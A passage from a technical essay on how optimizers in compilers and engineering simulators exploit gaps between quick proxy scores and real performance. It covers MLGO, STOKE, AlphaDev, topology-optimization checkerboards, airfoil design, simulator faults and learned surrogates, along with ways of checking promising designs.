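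At Chen and Han's runtimes, such a loop could run ten layouts through detailed routing or 185 through global routing in 37 hours on one machine. If slack is normally distributed, the best of the ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations better than average. The best of the 185, chosen by its timing after global routing, would be about 2.4 standard deviations better. Routing that layout in full to confirm the result would take another 3.7 hours.

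## Compilers: choosing between code size, instruction count and measured runtime

A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs. Unlike a chip layout, a compiled program can be run and timed immediately, so an optimizer could score every candidate on the real objective, runtime. Most learned compiler systems instead use a score that is faster to compute, because a search may need to score millions of candidates, and timing is slow and noisy.

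### What a learned policy decides

Most research in this area uses LLVM, an open-source compiler framework. LLVM translates a program into an intermediate representation (IR), a simplified language that isn't tied to one processor. It then applies a sequence of passes that each rewrite the IR without changing what the program does, and finally generates native code for the processor. Many passes choose between several correct versions of the code. They normally use hand-written rules of thumb, which a learned policy replaces. Since the policy only picks among correct versions, a bad choice makes the program slower or larger but not incorrect.

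One such choice is inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. This removes the overhead of the call and often lets later passes simplify the copy, for example when an input is a known constant, but every copy takes up space.

Register allocation decides which values stay in registers, the processor's small set of fastest storage slots. If a program needs more values at once than there are registers, the compiler moves some to memory and adds instructions to store and reload them. A learned policy can choose which value to move.

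Choosing a pass order involves far more options. *CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti and colleagues, 2021) presents a toolkit from Facebook that lets an optimizer apply 124 LLVM passes in any order, repeating or omitting passes. The toolkit also covers GCC, another widely used compiler, whose 502 settings allow roughly 10^4461 combinations.

### What each reward costs and leaves out

A modern processor starts several instructions in the same cycle if none needs another's result, which engineers call parallel issue. It predicts which way each conditional jump (a branch) will go, and typically loses 15 to 20 cycles when the prediction is wrong. It also keeps recently used data and instructions in caches, so the same load can take four cycles or several hundred. Rewards that take little compute leave out some or all of these effects.

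Cummins and colleagues timed a million readings each of three rewards, and the table uses their averages.

| Reward | Cost of one reading | Noise | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static instruction count (instructions in the IR) | 0.4 ms | None | How often each instruction runs and how long it takes |
| Binary size | 98 ms, because the compiler must generate native code | None | The same |
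| Dynamic instruction count (instructions executed) | One run, or a sum over a stored profile of earlier runs | Little or none on fixed inputs | Slow instructions, caches, branch prediction, parallel issue |
| Static latency model (sum of each instruction's typical delay) | One table lookup per instruction | None | Caches, branch prediction, parallel issue |
| Measured time | 614 ms for one run | High | Inputs and machines outside the test |

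At these averages, scoring a million candidates by static count takes about seven minutes. Timing each candidate once takes a week, and timing each 30 times takes seven months.

Timing also requires a program that runs and has suitable inputs. CompilerGym includes more than 1.1 million stored programs, but an optimizer can time only the 23 in the cBench collection. The only other programs it can time are random C programs generated by Csmith.

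Code size is repeatable only if the compiler is deterministic. Cummins and colleagues found an LLVM pass that sorted blocks of code by their memory addresses, so its output changed from run to run, and they removed the pass from the toolkit.

### One loop, four scores

Suppose a loop adds up 1,000 numbers. Each iteration has four instructions, which load a number, add it to a running total, subtract one from a counter, and jump back unless the counter is zero. The loop executes 4,000 instructions.

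A compiler can unroll this loop four times, so that each iteration handles four numbers. Each iteration then takes 10 instructions (four loads, four additions, one subtraction and one jump), and the loop runs 250 times. The code is 2.5 times as large but executes only 2,500 instructions, 37.5% fewer than before. The change would therefore lower a reward based on code size and raise one based on executed instructions.

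Suppose a load takes four cycles and every other instruction takes one. The total latency falls from 7,000 cycles to 5,500, and a processor that finished each instruction before starting the next would save that full 21%. But a processor that can start four instructions per cycle already completes about one iteration of the original loop per cycle. Each addition needs the total from the previous one, so the 1,000 additions take at least 1,000 cycles in both versions.

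| | Original loop | Unrolled four times |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the program | 4 | 10 |
| Instructions executed | 4,000 | 2,500 |
| Sum of latencies, in cycles | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| Time with four instructions started per cycle, in cycles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

The compiler would also have to keep several separate totals and combine them at the end to gain anything on the wider processor. Unrolling can slow a large program down if the enlarged code no longer fits in the instruction cache.

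Fewer instructions can also take longer. A program can divide a 32-bit unsigned integer by 10 with a single division instruction, or it can multiply the integer by 3,435,973,837 and shift the result right by 35 bits. Both methods give the same answer for every input because the constant is 2^35 / 10 rounded up. If, for illustration, the division takes 25 cycles, the multiplication three and the shift one, the two-instruction version takes four cycles instead of 25. Both instruction counts favour the division, but a latency model correctly favours the multiplication and shift.

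### Inlining, where size is the goal

Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, replaced LLVM's inlining rules with a small neural network. They chose to optimize size instead of speed because size is easy to measure and has no noise. Their ideal reward for inlining one call is:

reward = caller's size before − caller's size after + size of the called function, if the compiler can now delete it

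The reward for not inlining a call is zero. Suppose a 40-byte function has only one caller, and inlining it makes that caller grow from 200 bytes to 225. The compiler can then delete the original function, so the reward is 15 bytes. If other code also calls the function, the compiler must keep the original, and the reward is −25 bytes.

However, the compiler doesn't know these sizes when it has to decide, because it generates native code only after inlining, and further inlining may change both functions. Trofin and colleagues therefore compiled each whole file and used the total size reduction relative to LLVM's existing rules as the reward, rather than training on size estimates. This reward was exact, but it gave only one number for all the decisions in a file, so training needed more data.

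The policies were trained on a Google search application of more than 28,000 files and compared with -Oz, LLVM's setting for the smallest code. After about 12 hours of training, reinforcement learning produced code 4.95% smaller than -Oz did. A larger network reached 5.94% using evolution strategies, which randomly perturb the network's weights and move towards the perturbations that score well, but this took about 150 hours and nearly five times as many parallel workers. The policies also shrank programs outside the training set. Four months later, after both the compiler and the programs had changed, they still beat -Oz, though by somewhat less in places.

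Code size is the actual goal, not a proxy, when code has to fit in a fixed space or users have to download it. Google uses the size policy for Chrome on Android phones, the Fuchsia operating system on Google Assistant devices, and a fixed-size boot partition in its cloud, according to Trofin's *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM*, the slides for a 2022 panel by Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, reports size savings of up to 20%. A team would still have to check that the smaller program isn't noticeably slower.

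### Register allocation, where the goal is speed

To optimize for speed, Trofin and colleagues planned to avoid benchmark runs, which they expected to be too slow and noisy for training at scale. They proposed a separate approximation of runtime for each type of decision. For inlining, this was a weighted sum of the number of instructions executed and the number of cache lines (the blocks in which a cache stores memory) that the running code needs. The cache-line count covers the main effect that an instruction count misses when a compiler makes many copies of a function.

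For register allocation, the approximation counts the instructions that poor choices add. LLVM's *RegAllocScore.cpp* defines the score as a weighted sum of loads, stores, copies and recomputed values, each multiplied by how often its part of the program runs. If moving a value to memory adds one store and one load, the pair counts as 2,000 instructions before weighting in a loop that runs 1,000 times, and as two in code that runs once. According to the patch that added the score, *Add score calculation for training* (mtrofin, 2021), the training reward is the percentage reduction in the score relative to LLVM's existing allocator.

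This metric counts only the executed instructions that register allocation affects (a restricted dynamic instruction count). It takes little compute because the execution frequencies come from a stored profile, but the profile has to resemble what users currently do.

Google then tested the policy by measuring how many queries its servers could answer per second. Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021) report gains of 0.3 to 1.5% on selected internal applications in *MLGO Regalloc*, a proposal to LLVM's developers. According to Google's blog post *MLGO* (2022), the improvement persisted for months after deployment. Trofin lists Search and the Bigtable database among the users.

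These figures cover only "selected" applications, so they leave out any that didn't gain. They also don't show how well the score ranks one policy against another. Still, this is better evidence than most proxies have, because the gains appeared in real server software. The score probably works better here because the allocator's decision is narrow. The allocator leaves the program's calculations almost unchanged and mainly affects traffic between registers and memory, which is what the score counts. Values that it moves out of registers usually stay in the nearest cache, so each extra load takes a similar amount of time.

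### Pass order and language models

The order of compiler passes can change almost everything about a program, so no narrow count captures its effects. Cummins and colleagues ran five search methods on the cBench programs, giving each method an hour per program and optimizing code size and runtime in separate searches. They scored runtime by the median of three timings during the search and the median of 30 for the final result.

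The methods ranked differently depending on the reward. Random search came last on instruction count, with a 1.048× improvement over -Oz, but second on runtime, with a 1.078× speedup over -O3, LLVM's usual setting for speed. OpenTuner, a general-purpose tuning program, came second on instruction count, but when it searched on runtime, it produced programs that took about 22% longer to run than with -O3. Cummins and colleagues note that the best settings differed for every program and every target.

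Slow timing may explain part of OpenTuner's result. At the average measurement times above, an hour is enough to time about 2,000 candidates three times each, or to take about nine million instruction counts. Applying a pass takes another 7.5 ms on average, so a search on instruction count could try several hundred thousand candidates in that hour. An accurate reward can therefore lead to a worse program than a rough one if measuring it leaves too little time to search.

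The training programs can also represent the programs users compile poorly. Cummins and colleagues trained four reinforcement learning systems on random programs generated by Csmith, with instruction count as the reward. The best system beat -Oz by a factor of 1.245 on new Csmith programs, but improved on -Oz for only two of 13 other collections. On GitHub code, its output was nearly 2% larger than -Oz's, and training on GitHub code instead of Csmith programs didn't fix this.

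Recent work has language models choose the passes. *Compiler-R1* (2025) trains one with reinforcement learning and includes the instructions the model receives during training. The model must propose a sequence of passes that reduces the total instruction count, and a tool reports how the count compares with -Oz. If the sequence doesn't beat -Oz, the model calls a search tool, and if that fails, it answers with -Oz. *AwareCompiler* (2025) also has a language model minimise the instruction count, with a database of recommended sequences to consult, and its instructions define success as any improvement over -Oz.

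This reward is practical for training because it is exact and takes less than a millisecond to compute. But both systems count instructions in the program's code, not instructions executed, so unrolling the loop above would lower the reward even on a machine where it cut runtime by a fifth. Improvements over -Oz are also weak evidence about speed, because -Oz reduces code size even when that makes the program slower. These systems suit phones and embedded devices better than servers.

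### STOKE's latency sum

A superoptimizer searches for the best instruction sequence for a short piece of code instead of applying standard passes. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes one called STOKE, which makes random changes to a sequence to minimise an objective with two terms, one for incorrect results and one for slowness. STOKE estimates slowness by adding up the average latency of each instruction.

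Compiling and timing each candidate inside the search would have been far too slow, because averaging out timing noise takes many runs. In tests, the latency sum correlated well with measured runtime, except for programs with unusually high or low parallelism, which a sum of latencies doesn't reflect.

STOKE corrects for this at the end by timing every candidate whose cost is within 20% of the lowest and returning the fastest. On a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, it found code 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the GCC compiler's best, and slightly faster than an expert's hand-written version. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) describes a learned version of STOKE that keeps the two-part cost and measures speed by either a latency sum or runtime on test cases.

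Timing the final candidates can't make up for a search that covers too little of the program. STOKE can't handle loops, so for a routine that walks through a linked list, it optimized only the loop body. Each iteration still copied the current position to and from memory. GCC kept that value in a register for the whole loop, and its code was faster.

### AlphaDev's two rewards

AlphaDev, a reinforcement learning system from DeepMind, builds short routines one instruction at a time. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) gave it a different reward depending on the type of routine.

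AlphaDev's reward favored short programs for sorting exactly three, four or five items. These routines have no branches, so the processor executes every instruction exactly once, and program length was highly correlated with latency. AlphaDev sorted three items in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five items in 42 instead of 46. For four items, it matched the best known length of 28 instructions.

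However, Mankowitz and colleagues report that program length and latency were uncorrelated for the routines that sort up to four and up to five items. The difference arises because these routines must first branch on the number of items in the input. The standard version for up to five items contains a separate sorting procedure for each input length and has 115 instructions. Any single input uses only one of those procedures, so removing instructions from the others saves no time. When AlphaDev optimized for program length, it cut the number of instructions from 115 to 63, or by 45%. When it optimized for measured latency instead, its best program was only 5.8% faster than the standard one.

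AlphaDev trained part of its network to predict latency because measuring it for every candidate would have been too slow. It then timed less than 0.002% of the programs it generated. It explored at most 12 million programs per routine, so it timed no more than about 240. Each timing combined many measurements of the program on 10,000 random inputs, spread across several machines.

"Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning" compared AlphaDev with a random search based on STOKE, which minimised length and then timed every correct program it had found. This search matched AlphaDev on the branch-free routines when it started from a nearly optimal program. On the branching routines, AlphaDev's programs were faster, even when the random search started from a nearly optimal program. Timing the programs afterwards did not help there, because the search had looked for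 short programs and length had little to do with speed.

Even among the branch-free routines, the shortest program wasn't always the best choice. When Mankowitz and colleagues translated the five-item routine into C++ for LLVM's standard library, they used a version with 43 instructions instead of 42 because the result was more efficient. The new library code was up to 70% faster for sequences of five items, but only about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000.

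### Filter by the proxy, then time the finalists

If speed is the goal, it makes sense to search with a proxy that is quick to compute, keep a shortlist of the best candidates, and choose among them by measured time on the target machine. If code size is the goal, an optimizer can minimize it directly and needs timing only to check that the program hasn't become unacceptably slow.

Suppose a search has 1,000 candidates with normally distributed speeds, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with speed. The candidate with the best proxy score is on average 1.6 standard deviations faster than the mean. If you time the best 20 by the proxy and keep the fastest, the average gain is about 2.85 standard deviations, assuming the timings are accurate. Timing 20 random candidates gives 1.9 and timing all 1,000 gives 3.2, so timing the top 2% by proxy score achieves most of the available gain.

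The gain depends on how well the proxy correlates with speed. If the two are uncorrelated, the shortlist is no better than a random sample and the gain is 1.9. At a correlation of −0.3, the gain drops to about 1.1, so the shortlist is worse than a random one. A team can check the correlation beforehand by timing a few dozen varied candidates and comparing their order with the proxy's, as researchers did for chip layouts.

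Programs should be timed on the machine that will run them, because the fastest version can depend on the processor. Schkufza and colleagues give the example of a routine that cycles through three values. A well-known book of programming tricks recommends a clever sequence of bit operations, which is faster than branching on processors that lack a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. 64-bit x86 processors have conditional moves, and STOKE found that the obvious version was better on them.

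The shortlist should also include the compiler's default output, as *Compiler-R1* does for size by falling back on -Oz. Then, apart from timing error, the search can't return a program slower than the default.

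## Simulators: designs that score well because of numerical error

Testing a wing or a bracket means building it, so engineers score most candidate shapes with a simulator, a program that solves the equations of physics approximately.

A computer cannot calculate the air speed or the stress at every point, so a simulator divides space into cells (together called a mesh) and time into steps, and calculates a limited set of values. This causes discretization error. Smaller cells and steps reduce the error but take more computing time.

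The cells produce a large set of linked equations, which many programs solve by repeatedly improving a first guess. The program stops when the residual, the amount by which the equations still fail to balance, falls below a chosen solver tolerance. The answer depends slightly on that choice.

Model error remains even with tiny cells and exact solutions, because the equations simplify the physics. For example, most programs replace the small swirls in turbulent air with an average effect instead of calculating each one.

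These errors vary with the design, so they can change the ranking, which an error that was the same for every design would not do. Suppose a simulator understates drag by 4% for shapes with a certain wrinkle and is exact for all others. An engineer who draws only smooth shapes would never notice, but a search for low drag would add the wrinkle to any shape whose true drag it raises by less than about 4%.

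The optimizer's curse applies here too, but the error is repeatable. Running the same simulation 30 times usually gives the same wrong answer, so averaging the runs doesn't remove the error the way it removes noise from program timings.

### Checkerboards in topology optimization

Topology optimization determines where a structure should have material. An engineer specifies a region, the loads, the supports and a limit on total material, and the program divides the region into small cells called finite elements. It then searches for the arrangement of solid and empty elements that deforms least under the loads.

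Deciding whether each of thousands of elements should be solid or empty is very hard, so most programs let each element take any density between 0 and 1. A popular rule, SIMP, makes an element's stiffness proportional to its density raised to a power p. With p = 3, an element at half density uses half the material but has only one-eighth of the stiffness. In-between densities therefore give little stiffness for the material they use, so the search moves towards solid and empty elements.

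Topology optimization often produces areas where solid and empty elements alternate like a checkerboard. *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization* (Sigmund and Petersson, 1998) reports that researchers at first believed these patterns were some sort of optimal microstructure. Later studies compared the simulated stiffness of a checkerboard with that of evenly spread material and found that the simulation overestimated the checkerboard's stiffness.

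The error comes from the simplest square element, which has a node at each corner. The program calculates how far each node moves and interpolates the movement of the material in between. Two solid squares that touch at one corner share a node there, so the program treats them as firmly joined, although real squares that met only at a point would transmit almost no load.

The simulated checkerboard has half the stiffness of solid material. When the sheet is stretched evenly, each solid square pulls on opposite corner nodes with equal and opposite forces. Every interior node joins two diagonally opposite solid squares, and their pulls on it cancel, so the node stays where the even stretch put it. The solid squares therefore resist exactly as they would in a solid sheet, but they cover only half the area.

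In the simulation, the checkerboard looks half as stiff as solid material, the most that any real arrangement of half the material could achieve. With a penalty exponent of p = 3, the same material spread evenly has one-eighth of the solid stiffness, so the checkerboard looks four times as stiff.

One way to prevent checkerboards is to use elements with eight or nine nodes. The extra nodes let each square deform more realistically near its corners, but they substantially increase computing time. Under SIMP, these elements prevent checkerboards only if p is small enough, with a limit of 2.29 in one example that Sigmund and Petersson cite. With p = 2.29, material at half density keeps about 20% of the solid stiffness, so a simulation with these elements presumably still gives a checkerboard about that much stiffness.

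The more common cure is a filter. At each step, the program calculates a slope for every element, meaning how much the structure would stiffen if that element gained a little material. The filter replaces each slope with a weighted average over nearby elements:

filtered slope of k = Σ H(i) × density(i) × slope(i) / (density(k) × Σ H(i))

The weight H(i) is the radius r minus the distance from element k to element i, or zero if that distance is greater than r. With r = 1.5 element widths, element k has a weight of 1.5, its four side neighbours have 0.5 each, and its four diagonal neighbours have 0.09 each.

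In a checkerboard, a solid element's side neighbours are empty and contribute almost nothing, so its filtered slope falls to about 48% of the original. An empty element has four solid side neighbours, and the formula divides their contribution by the empty element's near-zero density, which makes its filtered slope very large. The search therefore moves material from the solid elements to the empty ones, and the pattern breaks up.

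The filter also fixes a related problem, the design's dependence on the mesh. In an example from Sigmund and Petersson, a beam designed with 5,400 elements has many more thin members than the same beam designed with 600. Swapping one thick member for several thin ones generally improves the score, so without the filter, a finer mesh keeps producing finer structure and there is no final best design. Keeping r at a fixed physical length sets a minimum thickness that doesn't depend on the mesh.

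In 1998, the filter gave good results but had no mathematical justification. Bourdin (2001) proved that a filtered version of the problem has at least one solution and that finite-element calculations can approximate it. Commercial programs now include filters. In the Tosca Structure manual page *Settings of the Mesh Filter*, SIMULIA warns that a checkerboard result is not a valid design.

Sigmund and Petersson warn against blurring the finished picture with image-processing software, which some commercial programs did automatically. Blurring hides the pattern but keeps the layout, which the search selected because the simulation overestimated its stiffness.

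The filter keeps the search away from checkerboards, which works because engineers know exactly which pattern to exclude. It doesn't correct the evaluator, since four-node elements still overestimate the stiffness of checkerboards.

### Airfoils tuned to a few flight conditions

An aircraft wing has to work over a range of speeds and loads, but each simulation covers one condition, so the score is usually an average over a few conditions. Drela (1998), in *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, tried this approach on a wing section he had designed in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The wing operates at lift coefficients between about 1.0 and 1.5. The lift coefficient measures lift relative to wing area and airspeed, so it rises as the aircraft slows down. The optimizer minimised drag while keeping the thickness and a few other features fixed.

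| Lift coefficients sampled | Shape parameters needed to approach the optimum | Bumps on the airfoil | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | 13% less drag at 1.25, with the benefit confined to almost that single value |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Low drag near both values, a significant penalty elsewhere |
| Six values from 0.8 to 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Smaller penalties between samples, and a slight gain over the lower part of the range |

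The bumps have a physical purpose, which is to reduce drag. At the low speeds of a human-powered aircraft, the smooth flow near the surface detaches, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, leaving a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. Reattachment mixes this slow air into the flow, which causes drag. A bump in the right place fills the bubble and reduces the mixing.

The bubble moves as the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the flow separates off the bump and forms a larger bubble than it would on a smooth surface. At higher lift, the flow turns turbulent well ahead of the bump, friction rises quickly, and the wing soon stalls. With two or six samples, the optimizer put a bump at each sampled bubble position.

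Drela blames the problem he had set, which left out most of the conditions the wing would meet, rather than the optimizer or the flow solver. This is therefore a proxy gap rather than an evaluator exploit, and a more accurate simulation at 1.25 would not have closed it. He found the gap by calculating drag across the whole range, including the values between the samples, which served as a held-out test.

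Drela got a similar result with the RAE 2822, a well-known airfoil for speeds close to that of sound. Optimizing it at 0.74 times the speed of sound cut drag by 37% at that speed, mostly by removing a shock wave, but raised drag considerably at lower speeds. Optimizing at four speeds produced an airfoil that looked like an attractive improvement over the original, but it still had a significant bump at each of the four shock positions.

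Drela concludes that the number of sampled conditions must grow in proportion to the number of shape parameters. More parameters allow finer features, which can suit a narrower range of conditions. If the proportion is about one to one, an airfoil with 40 parameters needs around 40 flow calculations for every candidate. Using fewer parameters saves computing time but may exclude the best shapes. *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils* describes another remedy, which is to minimise drag at the main speed while capping it at a second speed. The cap prevents a large penalty at the second speed but leaves drag at the speeds in between unconstrained.

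### Faults in arithmetic and time steps

Evolutionary search has found faults in simulators that their programmers had missed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts from researchers whose searches did something unexpected. Lehman and colleagues chose these from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection doesn't indicate how often such faults matter.

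In one account, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution in 1997 to design control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. After finding no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, he suspected the simulator. The evolved programs produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero. Similarly, a 16-bit counter at its maximum of 65,535 returns to zero when one is added. The simulator then recorded no force and therefore no stress, although a real brake applying that force would have destroyed the aircraft.

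The computer scientist Karl Sims evolved virtual swimming creatures in a simulator that integrated their motion with the Euler method, which assumes that speed and force stay constant during each time step. Creatures that quickly twitched small body parts gained energy from the resulting errors and swam at unrealistic speeds.

A spring shows why fast motion is worse. Under the Euler method, the energy of a weight bouncing freely on a spring grows at every step by a factor of

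1 + (2π × frequency × step length)²

The total energy of a weight bouncing on a spring without friction should stay constant, but simulating it with the forward Euler method adds energy at every step. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that bounces once per second gains about 4% in energy over a second. One that bounces ten times per second ends with about 51 times its starting energy.

Researchers evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing those cells upwards, and the repeated pushes let the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the minimum number of cells, increasing the damping at the ground and changing how the simulator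 chose its time step.

Correcting a simulator once may not be enough to stop a search from exploiting its errors. A team searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms used an energy model that physicists had tested well. The search put all the atoms at the same point because the model gave that arrangement a very low energy. The physicists corrected the model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The model was probably accurate at ordinary distances between atoms but failed when the atoms coincided, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

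A missing constraint can produce an absurd design even when the simulator is accurate. Lehman and colleagues also describe an evolved lens system that beat two earlier designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. The optics were correct, but nobody had specified a maximum thickness.

### Learned surrogates

Accurate flow simulation is slow. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a set of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, lists about 90 processor-hours for one simulation of a car. A neural network trained on stored simulations, called a surrogate, estimates the result in 0.02 hours, about 4,500 times faster. The surrogate adds its own errors to those in the simulations it learned from, and the added errors tend to be largest for designs unlike its training examples.

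A surrogate that is accurate on average can still lead an optimizer to bad designs. If 20 numbers describe a car's shape, only a small fraction of their possible settings resemble real cars, and the training examples come from that fraction. Elsewhere, the surrogate's predictions are unreliable, and some are far too optimistic. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar et al., 2021) describes how a search that maximizes the surrogate's predictions leaves the region covered by the training data and ends at designs that score well but perform badly.

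Trabucco and colleagues tested a surrogate-based search on a simulated walking robot. The task was to choose 60 numbers describing the robot's body, given 25,009 examples with known performance, the best of which scored 0.565. They trained an ordinary surrogate on these examples, started from good ones and followed the surrogate's slope upwards. The resulting design scored 0.293 when actually tested, so the search made the robot much worse.

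Their own method, conservative objective models, changes how the surrogate learns. Ordinary training minimises the squared prediction error on the examples. The new training adds a penalty:

loss = α × (average prediction on adversarial designs − average prediction on the examples) + ½ × average squared error on the examples

The program makes adversarial designs by starting from the examples and taking 50 steps that increase the current surrogate's prediction, as an optimizer would. The penalty then lowers the surrogate's predictions for those designs. The later optimization also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

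The weight α controls how conservative the surrogate's predictions are. If it is too small, the predictions for strange designs are still too high, and if it is too large, the optimizer stays too close to the examples. Trabucco and colleagues adjust α automatically so that the difference between the two averages stays below a limit. They prove that, with a large enough α, the predictions at the end of the search are on average no higher than the true values. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about how neural networks learn and how sharply the true function can change.

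This was the only method that beat the best stored example on all seven tasks. On one DNA-design task, however, it scored 0.945, lower than the 0.977 scored by plain uphill search on an ordinary surrogate. The tasks come from *Design-Bench* (2022), which also found simple methods comparatively effective and noted that there was no reliable way to judge designs without testing them.

An engineering team should expect worse results than these tests report, for two reasons. Each method submitted 128 designs and was scored on the best one, so the score is of little help to a team that can build only one or two. In three of the seven tasks, the final scores came from a trained model rather than an exact calculation, so a design could also have scored well because of that model's errors.

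### Penalizing uncertainty

Another approach keeps an ordinary surrogate but lowers the scores of designs whose predictions are uncertain. For example, a surrogate might predict a 30% drag reduction for one car, give or take 15 points, and 22% for another, give or take 4. Subtracting the uncertainty leaves 15% for the first car and 18% for the second, so the search picks the second. This has much the same purpose as shrinking noisy estimates towards a prior expectation.

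The uncertainty estimate often comes from how much several trained surrogates disagree. Trabucco and colleagues included a version that scores each design by the lowest prediction among the surrogates. On the walking robot it reached 0.479, well above the single surrogate's 0.293 but below the best example. Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction, and the method then applies no penalty.

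Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, designed the wings of small gliders together with the control movements. They used NeuralFoil, an airfoil surrogate that reports its confidence in each prediction, and set a minimum confidence. Without the minimum, the optimizer drove the wing towards shapes for which the surrogate was unreliable, so a good predicted score there was weak evidence of a good design.

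Affinita and colleagues required confidence only near the speeds and angles along the glider's flight path, which they recalculated after each design change. Requiring it at every possible speed and angle would reject good wings because of conditions that the glider never meets.

### Predicted gains and re-simulated gains

Re-simulating the optimized designs in the slower simulator shows how much of a predicted gain that simulator reproduces. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) optimized cars until a surrogate predicted 30% less drag, then simulated 20 cars per method in OpenFOAM, an open-source flow simulator. In those simulations, the paper's own method reduced drag by 17.35% on average, and two rival methods reduced it by 20.63% and 19.27%.

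Part of the shortfall arises because the surrogate predicted only the drag from air pressure, while OpenFOAM also included friction along the surface. If optimization left friction unchanged, friction would have to make up 42% of the original drag to explain the whole shortfall. That seems too high for an ordinary car, so the surrogate probably overestimated the gain as well.

The researchers argue that their method's predictions matched the simulated drag more closely because it kept the shapes near realistic cars. Keeping them realistic is valuable if it also makes the cars easier to build, but the rival methods did better on drag alone.

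The gap between a design's predicted and checked performance depends on the objective. Fazliani and colleagues optimized airfoils with NeuralFoil and checked them with XFOIL, a slower flow program. When the objective covered several flight conditions, the error was at most 2.67% for each method's best design. When the objective was the lift-to-drag ratio at one condition, the error was about 9% for the best design and up to about 18% for some others. NeuralFoil's average drag error is only 0.37% in ordinary flow and 2.0% after stall.

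Fazliani and colleagues attribute the larger errors partly to the lift-to-drag ratio, which compounds the errors in lift and drag. Overestimating lift by 3% and underestimating drag by 5%, for example, overstates the ratio by 8.4%. The search also pushed designs towards the edge of the region where NeuralFoil is reliable. The comparison measures only the surrogate's error relative to XFOIL, which takes half a second to run and simplifies the physics considerably.

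ShapeBench's car task had no slower simulator to check designs against. Every optimizer found cars with very low predicted drag, but the cars had visibly unrealistic drooping rears. ShapeBench runs automatic checks on designs and then has a language model write a diagnosis, which in this case was likely surrogate exploitation. The unphysical shapes are good evidence of a problem, but only a simulation could show how much of the predicted gain was false.

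Better training data can narrow the gap. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares surrogates trained on different sets of airfoils. The best was trained on shapes from a generative model, and its predictions of lift-to-drag ratio along the optimization path had an R² of about 0.96 (1 is perfect) against simulation. This is a more relevant test than accuracy on random airfoils because it uses the designs the optimizer visited. But a path that starts with poor designs covers a wide range of ratios, so R² can be high even if the predictions are inaccurate in the last few steps, when the optimizer settles on a final design.

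### Checking a promising design

A team can start with the checks that take the least work and stop as soon as the gain disappears.

**Refine the mesh.** Simulate both the baseline and the new design again with smaller cells, shorter time steps and a stricter solver tolerance. Both need it, because their errors can differ. In this invented example, halving the cell size cuts the discretization error to a quarter, as it does in many simulators:

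| | Baseline drag | New design's drag | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mesh | 300 | 285 | 5.0% |
| Cells half as wide | 296 | 292 | 1.4% |
| Estimate for infinitely small cells | 294.7 | 294.3 | 0.1% |

The last row is the fine-mesh result plus a third of the change from the coarse mesh to the fine one. Nearly all the gain came from numerical error on the coarse mesh. A checkerboard also fails this test, because its simulated stiffness keeps falling as each square is divided into ever smaller elements with the pattern unchanged.

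Refining a three-dimensional simulation takes a lot of computation. *CANTO* (2026), a study of surrogates for simplified car shapes, uses simulations with about 22 million cells and 133,333 time steps. Halving both the cell width and the step length would multiply the work by about 16, so most teams can do it only for their final candidates.

Re-running a design in a solver that uses a different numerical method can expose numerical exploits, because the second solver is unlikely to contain the same fault. *CANTO* re-simulates each optimized car with the same mesh density and procedure that produced the surrogate's training data. This is the right way to isolate the surrogate's error, but any error in the original procedure affects both the surrogate's predictions and the re-simulation. Running Sims's creatures in another physics engine and the brake simulation with larger number formats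 would probably have exposed both exploits immediately.

One check is to perturb the design by moving its surface about as much as manufacturing would and varying the operating conditions slightly. Small changes have little effect at a genuine optimum with no active constraints, because performance is nearly flat there. Drela's single-condition airfoil fails this check, since its benefit vanishes when the lift coefficient changes a little. Shifting or rotating the mesh relative to the design also helps, because the real object has no mesh for its features to line up with. A pass proves less than a failure, since some simulator faults affect a wide range of designs.

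Checking that a simulation conserves mass, momentum and energy can expose numerical errors. A 20-tonne aircraft landing at 60 metres per second has 36 million joules of kinetic energy, and stopping it within 100 metres takes an average force of at least 360,000 newtons. A simulator that compared the brake's work with the aircraft's lost energy would have rejected a computed force of zero.

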